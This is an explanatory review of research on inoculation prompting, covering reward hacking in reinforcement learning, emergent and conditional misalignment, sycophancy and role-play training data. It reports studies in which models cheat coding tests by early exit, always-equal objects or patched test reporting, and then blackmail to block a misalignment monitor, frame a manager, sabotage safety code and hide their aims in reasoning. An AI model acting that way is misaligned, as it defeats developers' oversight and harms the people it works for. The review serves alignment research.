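Developers can avoid some of this damage by adding the prompt only to the examples that need it. In an early test of this selective inoculation, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half only, it reliably answered in French.

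That is harder when nearly every example contains both traits. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied datasets in which only 5% of the examples were clean, meaning that they showed the wanted trait alone. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, uses the inoculation prompt for every example except the clean ones. The researchers give the clean examples varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait, and repeat these examples until they make up 25% of training.

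The researchers compared this method with ordinary inoculation in six settings, including French text in capital letters and dangerous medical advice. When prompts did not ask for the unwanted trait, models trained with this method showed it less often in every setting, and on average they kept more of the wanted trait. In the three settings with harmful advice, they also showed less emergent misalignment.

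Repeating the clean examples explains only part of the stratified method's advantage over ordinary inoculation. A comparison model trained on the same examples, repeated equally often but all with the inoculation prompt, did better than ordinary inoculation but worse than the stratified method. The clean examples seem to help by showing how the assistant behaves when nobody asks for the bad trait. Infants may draw a similar lesson when an adult lights a lamp twice with her head and twice by hand, since hardly any of them then copy the head touch.

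When the examples were sorted, treating flawed ones as clean made the unwanted trait considerably more common, while inoculating clean ones by mistake did little harm. A developer who is unsure whether an example is flawed should therefore inoculate it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues knew which examples were clean because they had built the datasets themselves, and they introduced sorting errors at random. A real filter might consistently miss the subtlest flaws, which could be more damaging. Their models still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt asked for it.

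### Less agreement without more correction

A model that stops agreeing with false claims should ideally say what is wrong with them, but it does not always do so. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether models do this on a rebuilt version of the greatest common divisor task. The experiments covered 16 inoculation prompts in two positions, with four training runs for each.

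Placing the prompt after the user's message worked best, reducing agreement with wrong answers by 20.9 percentage points on average and by 55.3 points with the most effective prompt. But the models corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while repeating the user's mistake. How strongly a prompt elicited agreement before training only weakly predicted its effect, which is another reason to be cautious about choosing prompts that way.

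Wichers and colleagues could have missed this problem. They measured sycophancy by how often a model confirmed a wrong answer, so a refusal and a correction both counted as improvements. They tested mathematical ability separately, on questions where the user had not proposed an answer.

The result makes sense if inoculation only limits what a model learns from its examples. After inoculation against Spanish, models could return to English because it was already their default. The users in the training examples of Wichers and colleagues were always right, so the assistant never had to correct one. If the original model rarely corrected users either, removing the pressure to agree would not teach it to do so. Clean examples of polite correction might teach it, but Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not test this in their sycophancy experiment, where the wanted trait was that the assistant should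 introduce itself.

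## Reward hacking that the training prompt permits

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing the intended task. In reinforcement learning, the model finds the cheat itself instead of copying it from a demonstrator's examples, so anything it learns about the kind of assistant that cheats comes from its own conduct. A training prompt that permits the cheat therefore changes the circumstances in which the model cheated, not the apparent motives of a demonstrator.

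### A coding model that learns to cheat

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They picked programming tasks that had been used to train the company's Claude models and had automated tests they knew a model could cheat. The model earned its reward if the tests passed, whether or not its code solved the problem.

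Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a cheat that the model tries, so the researchers gave it descriptions of three. The model could end the program before any test had run, using the signal that normally means success. It could return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. Or it could add a file that makes the testing software report every test as passed. In one version of the experiment, the descriptions were in the system prompt. In the other, they were in synthetic documents, invented articles and web pages added to the model's earlier training text.

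The model learned to cheat on nearly every task, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave elsewhere. The researchers measured this with six tests. Some asked the model about its goals, and others put it to work in a fictional company. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes two of these tests, which it adapted. In one, the company is about to install a monitor that can detect misalignment, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In the other, the model assists a trading firm that will give its AI programme a bigger role if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model can frame someone.

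In about half of its answers about its goals, the model's private reasoning showed it giving an acceptable answer to hide different aims. The researchers also asked it to work on the code of their own project, and in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage the work. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model built a weaker tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. Ordinary safety training with human feedback fixed its behaviour in chat but not in programming tasks.

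The model may have misbehaved without a plan. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes the model's bad behaviour as inconsistent between settings, and better explained by a general propensity to misbehave than by a coherent goal. Researchers found something similar in models trained on insecure code.

### Permission and prohibition

MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with different lines added to the system prompt. In the strictest version, they told the model not to hack. In the most permissive, they asked it to hack whenever it could, saying this would help the developers understand their training environments. In a milder version, they said only that the request was unusual because the task was just to make the grading script pass.

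Permitting reward hacking in the training prompt reduced final misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the cheating rate still exceeded 99% by the end of training. Models that learned to cheat despite a prompt prohibiting it were more misaligned than models trained without the prohibition.

In all these runs the model earned the same reward for the same cheats, and only whether the prompt permitted them differed. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, while one that cheats despite a prohibition is defying them. Marks and colleagues suggest that training strengthens whatever character would respond that way to the prompt. If so, the first model becomes more obedient and the second more defiant.

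The order of the results also follows from arithmetic. *Anatomy of Post-Training* treats a reward as a push from the model's initial probability of a response towards the probability that the reward favours. Write p₀ for the initial probability in the plain context, pₛ for the initial probability with the added line, and q for the probability towards which the reward pushes. Apart from a constant, the push in the plain context is r = β log(q/p₀), where β sets the scale. With the added line it becomes

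r′ = β log(q/pₛ) = r − β log(pₛ/p₀)

Suppose training raises the probability of a particular cheat to 99% and β is 1. If the model initially cheats 1% of the time, the push is about 4.6. A prompt line permitting the cheat that raises the initial rate to 50% reduces the push to 0.7, while a prohibition that lowers the rate to 0.1% increases the push to 6.9. Permission should therefore do the least damage and prohibition the most, even if the model never considers whether it has behaved well.

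### Repeating the result outside Anthropic

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main findings with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests they had altered so that correct solutions would fail. The system prompt hinted at two ways to cheat: exiting early and hardcoding the expected outputs. The models that learned to hack were hacking almost every time by the end of training.

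The misalignment score runs from 0 to 1 and averages ten measures, including the blackmail and framing scenarios. Five runs without a permissive prompt ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with prompts that made hacking acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. One of these prompts told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case."

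Other attempts to reproduce the result have been less successful. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a reproduction at the UK's AI Security Institute, in which four open models from two families reliably learned to hack but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. Jose and Stastny add that the reproduction found no measurable benefit from permissive prompts. This is weak evidence against such prompts, because the models had developed little misalignment to prevent. In its own experiments, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* found hacking without severe misbehaviour. The link from hacking to broad misalignment is less dependable than it appeared in the original experiment, and may vary with the model, the tasks and how the model learns of the cheats.

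A developer also wants the hacking to stop once the permission is removed, but results on this conflict. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression, but it can also pass by tampering with the file that checks the answer. The researchers trained two small Qwen models with a sentence added to the prompt that pointed to the loophole. Both models exploited it nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included that sentence and almost never when it didn't.

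Zhao and colleagues had a much weaker result on coding tasks. Without any protection, their model hacked 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. After training with an inoculation prompt, it hacked between 23% and 45% of the time, depending on the system prompt used in the test, and the rates varied widely between runs. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues in which the method gave only partial protection against hacking in reinforcement learning. Permitting hacking in the training prompt seems to be better at keeping misbehaviour from spreading than at stopping the hacking itself.

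### A belief in place of a permission

If a model generalizes from reward hacking to other misbehaviour because it believes hacking is wrong, then persuading it beforehand that hacking is fine should help. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The documents seemed to persuade the model. It spoke well of hacking when asked, held to this view in debate, and judged its own hacked solutions more favourably.

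It then went through the same reinforcement learning without a permissive prompt, and became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, above all five earlier runs (p = .008, the smallest value possible with so few runs). Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model more willing to disrupt the monitor, but a gap remained when the researchers left out the monitor test. Adding a permissive prompt during training still protected the model, although one of the wordings no longer worked reliably.

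In another experiment, documents did change what a model learned from reward hacking. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents before learning to hack gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model has presumably learned from its original training text.

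This result fits neither explanation of why permission works well. The model's answers describe hacking as acceptable, but it generalizes as if hacking were not, so either it has not adopted the belief or the belief does not affect what kind of assistant it takes itself to be. The documents also made the model start hacking sooner. On the arithmetic account, a higher initial rate of hacking should have left less for training to change, and so less to spread. Jose and Stastny tested only one model, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

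### Anthropic's use of permissive prompts

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in training its own models. Its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists the method, used "in our highest-risk settings", among several measures against reward hacking. The company had greatly expanded reinforcement learning but observed no significant increase in hacking over earlier models, except for a moderate rise in over-eager behaviour when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

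Two months later, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview called inoculation prompting a "backup mitigation". The company first checks training tasks for exploitable flaws, then monitors the model during training, and relies on the prompts to limit the damage from whatever it misses. It reported reducing but not eliminating the direct effects of reward hacking. Neither report compares its model with a version trained without inoculation prompts, so neither shows how much the prompts contributed.

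Permitting hacks in the training prompt can also interfere with other safeguards. When Anthropic tested its training monitor on a set of realistic hacks, the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. It missed one because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permissible. For the earlier report, Anthropic asked a model to rate every training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage power-seeking or sweeping real-world goals. No score exceeded 18, but the highest went to math problems with an inoculation prompt.

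### Correct answers and bad reasoning

Permission can matter even when the model does nothing wrong. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with several tests, one of which was incorrect. In a system prompt, they urged the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing a special case for the incorrect one. The model wrote the special case 28% of the time.

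The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked these by hand, removing two or three special cases that an automated judge had missed. All 146 remaining examples ended in an honest solution. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these examples without the system prompt that had urged it to cheat.

On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more than before. When the researchers left the original system prompt in the training examples, cheating fell, as one would expect after training on honest answers.

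The likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. In half of these passages it mentioned the tests, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that a test was wrong. In one, it considered adding a conditional statement to get around the incorrect test, then decided to write the correct function first. The prompt explains this preoccupation with the tests. Without it, the model seems preoccupied for no outside reason, just as the father would seem to open the door with his elbow for no outside reason if the tray were cut out of the film.

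The same examples also increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated a lot before training. Still, every model cheated more when trained without the original prompt than when trained with it. The effect therefore does not depend entirely on a hidden statistical trace that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own writing, although such a trace may explain why the effect was strongest in that model. When the study appeared, readers suggested training on the answers without the reasoning to find out how much the reasoning matters, and the researchers agreed that this would be informative.

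In a second paper, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* (2025), Azarbal and colleagues used this effect to reduce misbehaviour. In their method, called recontextualization, the model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The training program scores the responses, then updates the model as though it had written them under a prompt that permits misbehaviour. Models trained this way became less likely to write special-case code to pass incorrect tests or to flatter users, even though the scoring still rewarded such behaviour by mistake.

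MacDiarmid and colleagues used the permissive prompt both to generate responses and to train on them. This encourages the model to cheat, so there is more cheating for training to reward. Recontextualization avoids this by generating responses with a prompt that asks for good behavior, then training on them with the permissive prompt. The model also learns to behave well when the prompt permits cheating. However, the training is no longer fully on-policy, because the model wrote the responses to a different prompt.

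### Children's reasons for their own conduct

The social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often infer their attitudes as an outside observer would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. This is a closer comparison than the imitation experiments for a learner that works out what it is like from its own behaviour. Such a learner can explain away its own behaviour, as when a child who stays away from a toy because an adult has frightened her learns nothing from this about how much she likes the toy.

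In the original forbidden-toy experiment, an adult threatened preschool children with either mild or severe punishment if they played with a particular toy. *Changing attitudes by changing behavior*, a textbook chapter, reports that none of them played with it. Afterwards, those who had heard the mild threat liked the toy less than before, and significantly less than those who had heard the severe one. The children may have concluded that they did not much want the toy because the mild threat gave them little reason to avoid it, whereas the severe threat was reason enough.

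Freedman (1965), in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance*, tested whether this lasts. He told boys not to play with a very desirable battery-powered robot, under a severe or mild threat, and left them alone with it. Almost all obeyed. Several weeks later, those who had obeyed had another chance to play with the robot, and nobody mentioned the threat. According to the psychologist Robert Cialdini's retelling in *Influence*, 77% now played with it after the severe threat and 33% after the mild one, with about 20 boys in each group.

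In *Undermining children's intrinsic interest with extrinsic reward*, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing. A second group received the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and a third group neither expected nor received one. When the pens were back in the classroom one to two weeks later, the children who had been promised the certificate spent 8.6% of their free time with them, compared with 18.1% for the surprise group and 16.7% for the group with no certificate.

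Children in the surprise group received the same reward for the same activity as children who expected one, but only an expected reward can be a child's reason for drawing. Similarly, MacDiarmid and colleagues rewarded the same cheats in every run and varied only whether the prompt gave the model a reason for them. In both experiments, less carried over when an outside reason was present at the time.

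The finding on rewards has held up fairly well. In 1999, Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that expected rewards for taking part in an activity reduced later interest in it by about 0.4 standard deviations, while unexpected rewards did not. Judy Cameron and David Pierce have long disputed how far this applies outside the laboratory.

The evidence on threats is older and more limited, and a study of adults did not support a related prediction. In 2024, 39 laboratories tested nearly 4,900 people and found that those who felt free to refuse to write an essay against their own views changed their attitudes no more than those who had little choice. The study used essays rather than toys, but the theory behind Freedman's prediction also predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their attitudes more.

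Even if both findings are sound, the comparison with models is limited because Freedman's boys and the children with the pens encountered the same toy or activity again, whereas the misaligned coding models went from cheating on tests to sabotage and deception. A later experiment by Lepper is a closer parallel because it tested children on an unrelated game three weeks later. Those who had obeyed a mild threat were less likely to cheat than those who had obeyed a severe one, as if the mildly threatened children had come to think of themselves as good.

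Another difference is that a child can draw in order to get a certificate, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward changes the model's weights whether or not the model represents the reward or pursues it.

A strict prompt against hacking also differs from Freedman's severe threat, although both backfired. Freedman's boys obeyed, and the severe threat left them little reason to think they had wanted to, whereas the models disobeyed and were rewarded for it. The human equivalent would be a boy who played with the robot despite the threat and went unpunished, but Freedman gave only the boys who had resisted another chance to play with it.

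## Misbehaviour that returns with the training context

Researchers usually test an inoculated model without the prompt they added in training, since people will normally use the model without it. A model that passes such a test may have learned little of the unwanted behaviour, or may have learned to show it only when a prompt resembles the training examples. To check for the second possibility, Jan Dubiński and colleagues added hints of the training context to the test questions in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), and several models that had seemed safe misbehaved again.

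### Questions framed as class material

Betley and colleagues found almost no misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching. Dubiński's team, which included Betley, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data seven times and asked the resulting models the same eight questions. They again gave almost no misaligned answers.

The researchers then wrapped each question in text resembling the training requests. In it, the user claimed to be preparing class materials, said the purpose was legitimate, and added, "The answer you will write does not intentionally contain errors." With this wrapper, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. For example, when asked about gender roles, one model replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same wrapper, so the wrapper alone does not produce them.

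Tan and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2025. Given the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none.

The wrapper keeps the classroom setting but removes the reason for writing anything bad. Users in the training examples asked for flaws, whereas this user asks an ordinary question and rules out deliberate errors.

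GPT-4o, the main model in the original experiment, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the class wrapper, and 0.4% when the researchers put the questions in a template for a small web application. The teaching request seems to have protected GPT-4o more thoroughly than GPT-4.1. Unrequested insecure code causes less than half as much misalignment in GPT-4o, but if that were the only difference, its rate with the class wrapper would be nearly 3%.

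### Misbehaviour under harmless prompts

Dubiński and colleagues also trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on unrequested insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The copies gave misaligned answers under system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" and "You are a direct, honest assistant". They did so especially often when the prompt told them to speak bluntly and not worry about offending politically correct people. The highest rate of misaligned answers under any system prompt tested was 31%. The harmless prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code.

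An instruction to be truthful gives a model no reason to cause harm, so something else about these prompts must contribute to the misbehaviour. Every training example began with a short description of the assistant, and the models may have learned to misbehave when a prompt includes one. Instructions to be frank may also bring out any hostile opinions left by training, which would explain why the prompt about political correctness was so effective at eliciting misbehaviour.

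Tan and colleagues had already found that the prompt "You write insecure code" could bring back broad misalignment in inoculated models. That prompt refers to what the models did in training, so it is a less surprising trigger than a request for honesty.

### Who wrote the training answers

The surprise explanation of inoculation suggests one reason why misbehaviour returns with the training context. If the training prompt makes a response likely, but not as likely as training requires, the model still has something to learn and learns it with the prompt present. The model should have less to learn when it wrote the responses itself under that prompt.

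Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset they call Obvious Lies. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answer trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for "obviously incorrect answers" to trivia and truthful, helpful replies to everything else. GPT-4.1 said, for example, that Mars was the eleventh planet from the Sun. The researchers kept 6,000 questions to which both models had confidently given a false answer. They also discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", because a model trained on unfiltered samples of its own output would have almost nothing to learn.

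They then trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on its own answers (on-policy) and another on Qwen's answers (off-policy), both with the system prompt in place. When they asked the standard questions under the same prompt, the on-policy copy gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time and the off-policy copy 21.6%. Before training, the prompt had produced almost no misaligned replies. The standard questions are not trivia, so the models were also disobeying the prompt when they gave harmful answers.

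The copy trained on its own answers did not misbehave under two similar prompts, one asking for "obvious" answers to trivia and one for "right" answers. On-policy training therefore made the trigger narrower as well as weaker.

The benefit of on-policy training varies between models. In a version that described the wrong answers as a kind of game, it reduced misalignment under the exact prompt from 18.4% to 2.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1, but only from 16.1% to 15.1% in Qwen3-32B. The researchers then collected wrong answers from five models and sorted them by how probable each was under the model they would train. DeepSeek-V3.1 misbehaved under the training prompt 0.2% of the time after training on the most probable answers, and between 7% and 9% of the time after training on the two least probable sets. In Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.7% for the most probable answers to 15.8% for the second least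 probable set.

The same approach worked better with the teaching requests. The researchers replaced Claude's original insecure code with code that GPT-4.1 wrote itself. They did something similar with bad security advice, which users either requested for a training workshop or did not request. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to questions framed as class material.

| Training data | Another model's responses | GPT-4.1's own responses |
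|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, not requested | 64.1% | 44.5% |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| Bad security advice, not requested | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| Bad security advice, requested for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |

GPT-4.1's own responses caused plenty of misalignment when nobody had asked for them. But when they were paired with the teaching request, the class wrapper did not bring back any misalignment. A second run of the code experiment, which generated the responses differently, gave misalignment rates of 7.3% for Claude's code and 0.05% for GPT-4.1's own.

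### Adding the reasoning

Models trained by reinforcement learning often write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can include an innocent explanation, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from Qwen3-32B, with and without the reasoning behind them. When given the exact training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time if the training examples had included the reasoning and 6.3% if they hadn't.

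The researchers also compare the 3.1% with the 18.4% from their earlier experiment, but that comparison exaggerates the effect of reasoning. The earlier answers were at most eight words long, while the new ones had at least 20. Most of the drop also occurred in the model given only empty reasoning markers.

After training on DeepSeek's answers and reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time under the training prompt, slightly more than in the earlier experiment without reasoning.

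These results may help explain why permissive prompts worked so well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model learned from its own responses and reasoning. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added a permissive prompt to finished transcripts and used them for supervised fine-tuning, misalignment remained, especially in tasks where the model acts on its own. But their main tests left out the training prompt, so those tests do not show how the model would have behaved with it.

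### Bad data among good data

Misbehaviour can also return when the training prompts never asked for it. Wang and colleagues had found that diluting bad examples with good ones, or training on good examples afterwards, reduces emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues mixed unrequested insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told it to put its answer inside Python code, and with the same prompt it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

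The cue can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and all the other dishes were safe. When one in five recipes was poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

Training on good data afterwards was much more effective. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt. That is about ten times its rate without the prompt, but still very low.

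In the recipe experiment, no request or purpose separated the good examples from the bad, yet the model learned to misbehave in one context and not in another. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can lower its training loss by changing its behaviour in general or only when a certain feature is present. Good examples without the feature penalize the general change, so the model learns more of the conditional one. When the feature returns, the model misbehaves broadly, including on subjects other than cooking.

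### Is the changed prompt enough?

In their work on conditionalization, Riché and Warncke raise a broader objection to inoculation experiments. Adding a prompt in training and removing it for the test changes the context as well as the apparent reason for the behaviour, so a model may behave better simply because the test no longer looks like training. In their insecure-code experiment, replacing one ordinary system prompt with another between training and test reduced emergent misalignment. One irrelevant prompt also reduced it significantly, while rewording the inoculation prompt from example to example removed the protection.

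The controls that Tan and colleagues ran count against the strongest version of this objection, that any change of prompt is enough. Their placebo prompt and their meaningless string of symbols also changed the prompt, but neither worked. A change of prompt alone also can't explain why "You are Alice" protected a model only after it had learned to associate Alice with German.

The two sets of results may differ because Tan and colleagues used GPT-4.1, while Riché and Warncke used smaller models and trained only one copy in each condition. Both could also be right. A prompt that predicts the behaviour leaves the model less to learn, and some of what it still learns can become tied to any distinctive prompt used in training.

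Restoring the prompt should help show how much behaviour has become tied to it, but only if the prompt did not produce that behaviour before training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the prompts that protected best were also the strongest triggers when restored. This looks like conditionalization, but a prompt that forcefully asks for bad advice might also elicit bad advice from an untrained model. Riché and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for each prompt's effect on the original model. The Obvious Lies experiment largely avoids this problem because its prompt produced almost no misalignment before training, so most of the 11.6% and 21.6% must have been learned.

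### A context with a stated reason

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to build a training context that no ordinary prompt would resemble. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a base model with 120 billion parameters, then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of text about a special mode named by that token. In these documents, AI systems misbehave in the special mode so that researchers can study the results, and behave well everywhere else. The model was therefore trained on an explicit reason for the behaviour before it was trained on any examples.

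The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with system prompts that placed it in the special mode. When later tested without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time and misbehaved in 17% of answers on broader tests. A comparison model was fine-tuned with the same system prompts, but it had never been given the documents, and its token was a string of ordinary text. It gave risky advice 49% of the time and misbehaved in 41% of answers on the broader tests.

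The protection failed when the researchers used the ordinary English word "quarantine", which resembles the token's name. The table gives the results when they told the protected model, without using the token, that it was an AI assistant in one of three modes.

| System prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No mode mentioned | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
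| "Quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

With "quarantine", the model behaved about as badly as the comparison model. None of these prompts had much effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a prompt denying that the model was in the special mode often still brought the misbehaviour back, although this varied widely between runs. A model that had used the documents' explanation should have behaved well when told it was not in that mode.

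Part of the protection did not depend on the explanation either. Some models were given documents in which the special mode only made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing. These documents still reduced broader misalignment by an average of 13 percentage points, against 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. The content mattered more for risky advice, which fell by 9 points with the irrelevant documents and 32 with those about unsafe behaviour. It also mattered in reinforcement learning, where the irrelevant documents failed to protect the model.

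### Similar internal states

The wording of a prompt only partly predicts whether it will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to do so when it produces activations similar to the training prompt's. For example, "simulation" and "quarantine" look quite different but may put a model in a similar state. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a behaviour spreads further when the training prompt leaves the model closer to its default state.

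Comparing activations could help developers find triggers they would not think to test. But similar activations do not show that a model has represented a reason. Two prompts could produce similar activations because both mention a classroom, or because both describe an assistant in one short sentence.

### Closing the gap

Some remedies try to stop the model from learning a broad trigger. Dymkiewicz and colleagues developed a stratified method in which the clean examples are paired with several kinds of prompt, including neutral descriptions of an assistant, unrelated statements, and instructions that contradict the inoculation prompt. The model therefore practises good behaviour under prompts that look like the inoculation prompt but do not ask for the unwanted trait. The method addresses the kind of trigger that Dubiński and colleagues found in requests for honesty.

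Consistency training repairs the model afterwards. *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* explains that developers train the model to answer a prompt inside a wrapper that draws out unwanted behaviour as it would answer the same prompt without the wrapper. The method suits an inoculated model well, since the model already behaves properly without the inoculation prompt and the developers know the wrapper, having written it themselves.

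In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three open models that they had inoculated while training them on harmful datasets. The method reduced misaligned answers under the restored training prompt to nearly zero, and they stayed near zero without the prompt. Paraphrases of the prompt and indirect references to it also became much less likely to elicit misaligned answers. Each test had only 40 answers, so even a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, though the agreement between models makes a rate that high less likely.

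The method is less useful when nobody knows the trigger, because a developer with a few bad recipes hidden in a large dataset would not think to ask about fishing trips. The method also uses the model's behaviour under the plain prompt as its standard, and Gautam and colleagues cite work showing that consistency training can reinforce existing misalignment.

### A reason or a cue

After training on Claude's insecure code with the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 gives bad answers in a classroom setting even though nobody there needs them. The girl who saw her father open the kitchen door with his elbow would make a similar mistake if she started using her own elbow whenever there was a tray on the table, though her hands were free. She would have noticed that the tray and the elbow go together without understanding that the tray was the reason. GPT-4.1's mistake is worse because its bad answers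 spread from code to subjects that the teacher never mentioned.

The classroom request probably also reduced how much misalignment the model learned. When the test restored the classroom setting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 8.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% after training on the same code without the request. If the request had only confined the misalignment to classroom settings, most of it should have returned. The test wrapper did not exactly match the training requests, which may account for part of the gap.

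The surprise explanation accounts for why misbehaviour returns, why less returns when the model finds the training responses less surprising, and why none returned when GPT-4.1 trained on its own code with the teaching request. An account based only on the teacher's reason does not explain why training on Claude's code and training on GPT-4.1's code had different results, because the teacher gave the same reason for both.

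These experiments therefore weaken the claim that the model learned the demonstrator's reason. They do not rule it out for GPT-4o, or for GPT-4.1 trained on its own responses, since both behaved like a learner that had understood the teacher. But a model that found the requested code unsurprising would behave the same way. A better test would compare a teacher's request with a thief's, worded so that both make the same code equally likely. If the thief's request led to more misalignment, both with and without the training context, the purpose of the request would matter beyond its effect on how predictable the code is.

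## Role-play and stories in a model's training data

An assistant may write bad code because a teacher asked for it, or speak as somebody else because it was told to play a role. A model that understood that it was playing a role could learn the part without changing how it behaves as itself, much as a child can pretend a banana is a telephone without believing that it is one. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether models do this, using a set of answers that fit Adolf Hitler.

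### Ninety harmless answers

Jan Betley and others created the dataset in 2025 to study what they call weird generalization, in which narrow training changes a model in surprising ways. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the dataset has 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography. For example, when the user asks for a favourite composer, the assistant names Wagner. Many people could give any one of these answers, but together they identify Hitler. Each of the 90 questions includes an instruction to put the reply between a start tag and an end tag. Another 3,000 examples contain ordinary instructions and maths problems, which the model answered itself.

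After training on this mixture, GPT-4.1 behaves normally unless a question asks for the tags. With the tags, it mentions Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions are misaligned. The model therefore confines the character to one context even when nobody mentions role-play, probably because training on the 3,000 ordinary examples would penalize a wider change.

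### The answers framed as role-play

Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on the same data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They tested the copies on questions that asked for the tags. Without a system prompt, four copies never called themselves Hitler, and three did so in at most 1% of replies. Two did so more often, but the researchers still counted them as successes. The prompt failed to suppress the character in the tenth copy, which the researchers left out of the remaining tests.

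When the researchers restored the role-play prompt, the nine copies called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time, about three times the rate in models trained without it. The character also appeared under "When roleplaying, be funny!", "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Rates varied widely among the copies, ranging from 0% to 90% of replies when they were told to be funny. Models trained without the role-play prompt showed no consistent pattern under the same test prompts, so the wording of those prompts alone is unlikely to explain why the character appeared.

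Training with the role-play prompt was better at keeping the models from using the name outside the role-play than at keeping them from behaving badly. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, more than half the rate in models trained without the role-play prompt. With the prompt restored, the rate was 13%. Testing only who the models said they were would have overstated how well the role was separated from their behavior without the prompt.

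A second prompt worked much better. It told the model to answer personal questions as "a well-known 20th-century person" might. None of the models trained with it called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, and the character came back only under prompts very close to the original. According to the surprise explanation, the model should have less to learn with this prompt because it makes the answers easier to predict. But the prompt also specifies when the character should speak. Dubiński and colleagues changed both at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. They present the two prompts as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

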